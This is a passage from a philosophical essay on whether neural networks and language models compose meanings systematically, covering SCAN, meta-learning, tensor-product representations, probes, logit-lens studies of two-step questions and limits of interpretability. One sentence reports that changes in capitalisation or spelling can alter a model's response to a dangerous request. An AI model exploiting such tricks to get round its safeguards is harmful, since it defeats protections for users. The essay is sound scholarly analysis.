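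According to Russin and colleagues, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy on compositional tasks that were not in its training data, but could not generalise to completely new kinds of problem. They suggest that people might also generalise well only in domains where evolution or experience has prepared them.

Woydt and colleagues argue that this model does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks could implement symbol systems, so one systematic network would not be a counterexample. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would be one, so it matters how reliable the model was.

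They found two problems. First, ignoring which words and colours filled the roles, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The model could have memorised these patterns and used the examples only to work out each word's role. Second, when they ran every query ten times, the model's accuracy on its three worst episodes was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the episode with "fep" and "gazzer", it often tripled where it should have doubled. The only example of "fep" also contained "gazzer", but the other examples made clear what "gazzer" did, so a systematic reasoner should have been able to work out what "fep" did.

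The first problem seems more serious to me. Three episodes chosen because they were the worst are compatible with very high overall accuracy, although they show that the model was not reliable everywhere. Because the test reused old combinations, most of it did not require the model to combine rules in new ways. It still required the model to put new words into the right roles, which is a kind of composition and more than a list of memorised sentences could achieve. Accuracy on the other 21 episodes would better measure whether the model could combine rules in new ways.

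### People are not perfectly systematic either

Woydt and colleagues expect a successful meta-learning system to consistently avoid unsystematic errors, which is a demanding standard. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, think people and networks should be compared by the same empirical standards. In experiments, people rely on heuristics that depart from strict rules, and meta-learning networks capture the variety of their responses better than purely symbolic models do. Knowledge of the world also interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models.

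This weakens the first horn of the dilemma, since a network need not be more systematic than people to be a good model of them. But it doesn't make every error humanlike, and it would take an experiment to find out whether people would confuse "fep" with "gazzer" after seeing the same examples. Griffiths and colleagues themselves think that a gap in compositionality remains, though they describe it as "smaller than ever before". They mention that changes in capitalisation or spelling can alter a language model's response to a dangerous request.

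The early failures on SCAN are also a poor guide to current language models. Even GPT-3 reached 99.7% on a compositional version of SCAN when the prompt included intermediate steps and arranged the examples from easy to hard, up from 16.7% with a standard prompt. Some critics think this sensitivity to prompts suggests that the ability is fragile, but Russin and colleagues reply that people's performance also depends on the instructions they are given. Griffiths and colleagues add that language models are increasingly fluent in programming languages, which are paradigm cases of symbolic systems.

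These abilities are strong evidence of outcome compositionality. Their implications for the process are less clear, because testing compositional generalization requires knowing what the system has already seen. Lake and Baroni could remove "jump twice" from the training set, but people outside a company usually can't do the same for its large language models, which makes the best-performing models the hardest to test this way. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

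### What behaviour proves

Russin and colleagues say that the two horns of the dilemma need different evidence. Tests of behaviour can answer the empirical question of whether networks can reproduce systematic behaviour, and they think that recent networks plausibly can. Whether those networks merely implement a classical system depends on what happens inside them and on what counts as a classical system, which is a philosophical question.

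Russin and colleagues reject defining a classical system as anything that behaves systematically. That definition would let us classify a system without looking inside it, but it would make the classical theory empty. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols to explain systematic behaviour, and symbols cannot explain it if having them just means behaving systematically.

Vegner and colleagues object to the emphasis on behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about systematic representations, and a test of behaviour bears on it only if the task really requires them. Animal psychology provides a warning. Some animals passed a test of whether they understood "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that they were responding to how much variety there was in a set of items. Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases:

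| Result | What it shows about representations |
|---|---|
| Systematic behaviour, but the test is not valid | Nothing, because the model may have used a shortcut |
| Systematic behaviour on a valid test | Systematic representations, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right; proof requires looking inside |
| No systematic behaviour on a valid test | Either the model lacks systematic representations, or it has them and fails to use them |

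In the last case, one component of a model might represent the parts of a sentence correctly while a later component causes a wrong answer. In the middle case, a model that turned out to have no systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright, because it would explain systematic behaviour without such representations.

The table improves on Nefdt's treatment of behaviour because it separates good tests from bad ones. He is right that passing even a valid test does not prove that a system uses a compositional process, but it is still evidence of one. Showing that a test is valid is very hard, however, as Vegner and colleagues admit.

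Learning speed is another kind of behavioural evidence. If a grammar allows all combinations of its concepts, a systematic learner should need data in proportion to the number of concepts, while a learner that treats each combination separately should need far more. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jonathan Thomm and others, which found that the amount of data transformers needed to learn combined algorithms grew faster than proportionally. Like the SCAN results, this is evidence about particular models and tasks, but it is harder to attribute to the format of the answers.

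Researchers disagreed about how much behaviour can show. *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 79 people who worked on compositionality, conducted mostly in late 2022. The paper defines compositional behaviour roughly as giving a correct output for a whole input whenever the model gives correct outputs for its parts. About 53% thought existing behavioural tests were sufficient to assess whether a model was capable of this. Baroni, one of the creators of SCAN, called such tests "necessary, but not sufficient", which is closer to Nefdt's position than Nefdt's criticism of SCAN suggests.

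The survey is also one of the few works to discuss Nefdt's principles by name. McCurdy and colleagues accept the MPP, because a tester has to identify parts of the input before checking whether the model handles the whole consistently with them. They do not require the KPP, since the parts that people identify need not match anything in the model's internal computation. This position on behaviour is reasonable, but it raises a small problem for Nefdt's claim that outcome compositionality requires neither principle. Even if the outputs do not depend on meaningful parts, it is difficult to test them for compositionality without choosing some.

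Seventy-four percent of respondents did not think that evaluating a model's compositional behaviour requires finding interpretable parts inside it. This does not count against Nefdt, whose question was about process, and several respondents pointed out that the definition almost guaranteed this answer. Vegner and colleagues criticise the definition for ignoring the model's training data, because without that information nobody can judge whether the model is recombining parts or recalling whole examples.

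Some of the answers are now mainly of historical interest. In the survey, 88% of respondents thought that the models of the time did not show enough compositional behaviour, and 81% doubted that greater scale would solve the problem. Most (82%) also thought that the methods then available for analysing the models' internal representations were insufficient to identify the mechanisms behind compositional behaviour.

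## The search for meaningful parts inside language models

Nefdt ended the 2020 article with a partial solution. Researchers usually study one network at a time. He proposed that they also train different networks on the same text and look for structure that the networks share. The idea comes from physics, where an invariant is a property that stays the same under a transformation. Kent Johnson had already applied it to linguistics, suggesting that two grammars with the same predictions may express one underlying theory in different vocabularies.

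Nefdt also recommends ablation, removing a component of a network and measuring what changes. He cites experiments by Richard Meyes and colleagues on two image-recognition networks, which could recover from the damage after one more pass through the training data. Nefdt worries that this recovery would hide which parts matter, but investigators can avoid this by not retraining the network.

A more serious weakness of comparing networks is that two systems can compose the same sentence from different parts, so both could compose without sharing structure. Networks trained on the same text might also share structure because they learned the same shortcuts, even if neither composes. Comparison can suggest where to look for meaningful parts, but an investigator still has to examine what each network does with them.

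### Tensor products

In a footnote, Nefdt mentions a more direct approach. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) showed how a network could represent a structure without reserving any unit for a single part. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

The method divides a structure into roles and the things that fill them, and assigns a vector to each. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of products called a tensor product. It then adds up the grids for all the bindings.

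For example, let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). John as agent gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Mary as patient gives a grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The sum of the two grids represents "John loves Mary" without the verb, which would need its own role.

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
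| Second row | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Multiplied by (1, 1)/2 | (1, 0), John | (0, 1), Mary |
| Multiplied by (1, −1)/2 | (0, 1), Mary | (1, 0), John |

Multiplying a grid by (1, 1)/2 recovers the agent. The patient's contribution cancels out because the dot product of the two role vectors is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The parts are fairly easy to see here, since the first row belongs to John and the second to Mary. You can tell from the top-right number alone whether John is the agent. But suppose John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1) instead. "John loves Mary" then has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every number is the sum of a contribution from John and one from Mary. Multiplying the grid by (1, 1)/2 still gives John's vector, (1, 1).

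An investigator who searched this network for a unit that stands for John would not find one, and might conclude that the network had no meaningful parts. With the role vectors, though, the investigator could recover the parts immediately. Nefdt may therefore be right that networks "do not decompose homogeneously into separable units", even if the meanings they represent can be separated.

### Codes that trained networks learn

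Smolensky designed these codes by hand. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether recurrent networks learn something similar without being built for it. Nefdt cites this work in the same footnote, and it comes close to the comparison he recommends. The researchers trained five copies each of three kinds of network on the same 40,000 sequences of up to six digits. Each network had to compress a sequence into one vector and then reproduce the sequence from it.

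They then fitted tensor products to the vectors under six hypotheses about the roles. A digit's role might be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its neighbours, or its place in a tree. The sixth hypothesis, called a "bag of words", gave all digits the same role, which records the digits but not their order. To test each hypothesis, they replaced the half of the network that produced the vector with the fitted tensor product, left the other half unchanged, and measured how often the network still reproduced the sequence.

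For the network that read from left to right, the hybrid succeeded more than 99% of the time with positions from both ends, 87% with positions from the left only, and 11% with positions from the right only. The network that used trees fit only the tree roles. A third network, which read in both directions, fit none of the six hypotheses well and was also worse at the task.

The first two networks did the task almost perfectly but used different codes. A search for invariant structure could have missed the parts each network used, although comparing the networks helped show how a network's design affects its code.

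The digits had no meaning, so the experiment was about combining symbols rather than semantic compositionality, a distinction Nefdt insists on. The results were much weaker for four models trained on natural sentences. A bag of words approximated their vectors nearly as well as any structured code, even though it cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Structure helped more on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers replaced one tree-based model's vectors with approximations that used tree roles, a classifier gave the same answer as before on 76% of examples, compared with 58% for a bag of words.

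McCoy and colleagues conjectured that these models encoded a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure. They allowed that the models might use an untested role scheme, or a code that was not a tensor product. These models are much older than current language models, so the weak result for sentences is a poor guide to what language models do now.

### Can such parts be causes?

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991) argued that Smolensky had not answered the original challenge. When a classical system produces the symbol for "John loves Mary", it also produces the symbol for "John", which can have its own effects. In a tensor product, only the activity of the units is actually present. A mathematician can recover a vector for John, but this vector need not occur anywhere in the network, and if it does not occur, it cannot cause anything.

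Their second objection applied Fodor and Pylyshyn's general complaint about networks to tensor products, which they said make systematicity possible but not necessary. Hadley doubted that any other connectionist system of the time would do better if this analysis were correct. Guarini used Smolensky's model in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* to argue that networks could explain systematic representations without implementing a classical system. Fodor (1997) maintained in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still failed.

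In Nefdt's terms, the first objection is that a network could not have process compositionality by using a tensor product, even though the tensor product has state compositionality. This seems premature, because an investigator could test it by subtracting John's contribution as agent, adding Mary's, and seeing whether the rest of the network responds as if Mary were the agent. If it does, the part has an effect even though it is spread over many units. The second objection is harder to answer with an experiment like this, because results from one network cannot show that networks must be systematic. But Nefdt's puzzle is about what a particular network does, so the first objection matters more to it.

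### How to test for a part

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out two conditions that an internal state must meet to represent something. The information condition is that the state reliably carries information about that thing. The use condition is that the system uses this information in later processing, so that changing the state changes behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state represents.

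Their example is grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to track that "keys" is plural. Researchers test the information condition by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal states whether the subject is singular or plural, and then trying it on new sentences. They test the use condition by removing the information about number and leaving the rest alone. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, it was using the information. Karim Lasri and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 and found that erasing number impaired agreement.

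A successful probe is not enough, because a network can contain information that it never uses. The intervention would also answer Fodor and McLaughlin's worry about causes.

Errors provide a further test. If a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether the probe reads the subject as plural. If it does, and shifting the state towards singular makes the model produce a singular verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner add that a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to represent something. Saying what it is supposed to represent requires a theory of its function, usually based on what training selected it to do. Nefdt leaves open what meaning is, so his puzzle may not require such a theory.

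The two conditions also make Nefdt's definition of a meaningful part easier to apply. He required a part to play a significant role in the meaning of the whole, but did not explain how to test this. An intervention measures the size of that role, although someone still has to decide how large an effect counts as significant.

Some of the evidence concerns how models track which things go together. Millière and Buckner describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models add a "binding ID" vector to the representations of an entity and its attribute. If a text mentions two people and where each lives, the vectors could link each person to the right city. This resembles Smolensky's idea, since it represents a relation by adding vectors. Other researchers studied a small transformer trained on an artificial task and identified separate attention heads that passed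 on information about position and retrieved the arguments of functions. These results come from specific tasks, but they identify components and what they contribute, which Nefdt thought nobody could do in 2020.

### Two-step questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate results of a computation. Each of their 18 tasks applies a function f to an input x and then a function g to the result, giving g(f(x)). One task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Another asks for the birth year of a film's director. For *Cape Fear*, the intermediate result is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. Other tasks use arithmetic, songs, landmarks, companies, spelling and colours. The standard prompt gives ten inputs with their final answers, followed by a new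 input, without describing the functions.

The models tested, which are no longer current, often failed to compose two functions even when they could compute each one separately. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed in 20% to 100% of such cases, depending on the task. Across four selected tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, failed on 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

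The researchers then used a method called the logit lens to study how the 3-billion-parameter model got its correct answers. The last step of a language model converts its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from earlier layers, to show which tokens already score highest there. If "authentic" ranks highly in a middle layer and "auténtico" overtakes it later, the model has probably found the opposite before translating it.

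To measure this, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the reciprocal of the intermediate answer's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on) and used the highest value in any layer. They represented each answer by its first token. For some tasks, they also counted a second possible route, such as translating the word first and then finding its opposite. They limited the analysis to the 12 tasks that had at least ten examples in which the model got every step and the final answer right.

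Nearly every example of the antonym task showed a clear trace of the English opposite before the Spanish answer. The film task almost never showed a detectable trace of the director. Even tasks as similar as adding 10 and doubling, and adding 100 and doubling, could differ. Of all the examples, 82% scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed either to compute the intermediate answer or to skip it.

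Accuracy was only weakly related to the mechanism. Differences in the intermediate scores accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22). Traces of the intermediate answer also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong. This is good evidence for Nefdt's claim that outcome compositionality does not entail process compositionality, because the same model can give correct answers with or without a compositional process.

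#### Does the model use the intermediate answer?

The logit lens tests only the information condition, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They copied an internal state from one run of the model into another whose task had the same first step but a different second step. For example, they might take a state from the run that turns "philosophical" into "practical" and then into German "praktisch", and insert it while the model is computing the Spanish opposite of "bogus". If the state carries "practical" and the model uses it, the output should shift towards the Spanish word for "practical", which answers neither original question.

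This happened to some extent. On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score for the new combination rose by 0.20. The score for the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the copied state must also have carried either that answer or something about translating into German. The effects were smaller for tasks about companies. They were generally larger where the logit lens had found an intermediate answer, which supports the distinction between the two mechanisms.

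The evidence that the model skips a step is weaker. No other task started by finding a film's director, so the film result seems to depend on the decoding alone. The logit lens can miss information that is not in the form the model's last step uses. A second decoding method gave broadly similar results, but better tools might find more. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report preliminary results from a lens that finds the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses.

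#### What the model treats as one step

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested, for each task, how well adding a single fixed vector to the representation of each input gave the representation of its final answer. The better this worked, the less sign there was of an intermediate answer (r² = 0.65). They suggest that the model may treat relations it learned well in training as primitives, and compose only when it has no such shortcut. A model might then go from a film to a year in one step, much as English speakers go straight from "kick the bucket" to dying.

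This comes close to answering Nefdt's question about what a machine takes to be a part. The same relationship held in all five Llama and OLMo models tested, with an average r² of 0.66. This consistency is also some evidence for Nefdt's idea that different networks share structure, though the models did not all learn from the same data, and one was a further-trained version of another. The shared structure was a rule about when models compose, which a search for identical components could easily miss.

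However, two-step recall differs from working out what a sentence means. Someone can understand the title *Cape Fear* without knowing that Martin Scorsese directed the film, so he is not part of the title's meaning. The phrase "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" would be a better case, because it contains the description of the director as a constituent, but the standard prompts gave only the title. The experiment shows that researchers can sometimes tell whether a model computes an intermediate result, but not that the model builds the meanings of phrases in the same way.

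### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, studied something closer to ordinary meaning. They tested twelve models from four families on three kinds of inference:

- **Adding an adjective.** If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
- **Moving to a broader category.** A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
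- **Misleading compounds.** A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

They compared the models' answers with the information they could recover from the models' internal states. For the first two tasks, they trained probes to predict the correct answer from those states. For the third, they compared the vectors for the words. These results were above chance across models and layers, and for the first two tasks they usually peaked in the middle layers. The models' own answers were much less consistent. On the first task, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 78 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterwards.

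Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional structure but do not reliably use it in their answers. The first claim is too strong. A probe that predicts whether "small elephant" implies "small animal" shows that the model contains information relevant to the answer, but not that it computed this information from separate meanings for "small" and "elephant". The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the information affects the answers, so the experiment addresses the information condition but not the use condition.

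The low scores are also hard to interpret. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question on a balanced test. A model that did this might still compose the meanings correctly but respond badly to the prompt. Vegner and colleagues had warned of this, and the probe results are some reason to take it seriously.

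### When a decomposition is informative

Even a successful decomposition may show very little if the investigator is free to choose any parts and any rule for combining them. Zadrozny's proof that one can recode any meanings as compositional shows why. Suppose m(s) is the meaning of an expression s, however irregular the language is. Zadrozny constructed a new meaning μ(s) for every expression, such that

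μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The first equation makes the new meanings compositional, because the meaning of s followed by t depends only on the new meanings of s and t. The second recovers the old meaning by applying the new one to the expression itself, so the new meanings can contain all the irregularities of the old ones. For example, the new meaning of "kick" could include a special entry for when it is followed by "the bucket". The construction is not evidence that a speaker or a network uses it.

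Researchers have found a similar problem in interpretability. To show that a network runs an algorithm, they look for a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states, then check that changing a state has the same effect as changing the variable. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. They also found a perfect match for language models with random weights, which could not do the task, so the match came from the mapping rather than the models.

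In the same year, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that even very small networks can have too many explanations. They searched exhaustively through possible explanations of networks that computed simple logical functions, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could fit the same network.

These results are a problem for anyone seeking a single correct list of a network's parts, but some decompositions are still better than others. McCoy and colleagues restricted themselves to a fixed set of roles and a linear mapping, and most of their hypotheses failed for at least one network. Assigning roles by position from the right, for instance, worked only 11% of the time on the network that read from left to right. Because the method can fail this badly, its successes are evidence about the network's structure. The best evidence therefore comes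 from simple mappings that also predict the effects of new interventions, and researchers should check that the same method fails on a network with random weights.

Having several explanations also matters less for deciding whether a model is compositional, because that does not require a complete list of its parts. We would remain uncertain only if an equally simple explanation involved no composition.

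Some leading researchers now put less emphasis on explaining whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. The team has since moved towards safety work with nearer-term uses, such as detecting misaligned behaviour and finding its causes. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. But answering Nefdt's question does not require explaining the whole model. To find out whether a model composes "small elephant", researchers would need to identify states that carry the meanings of the two words, change one of those states, and correctly predict how the model's understanding of the phrase changes.
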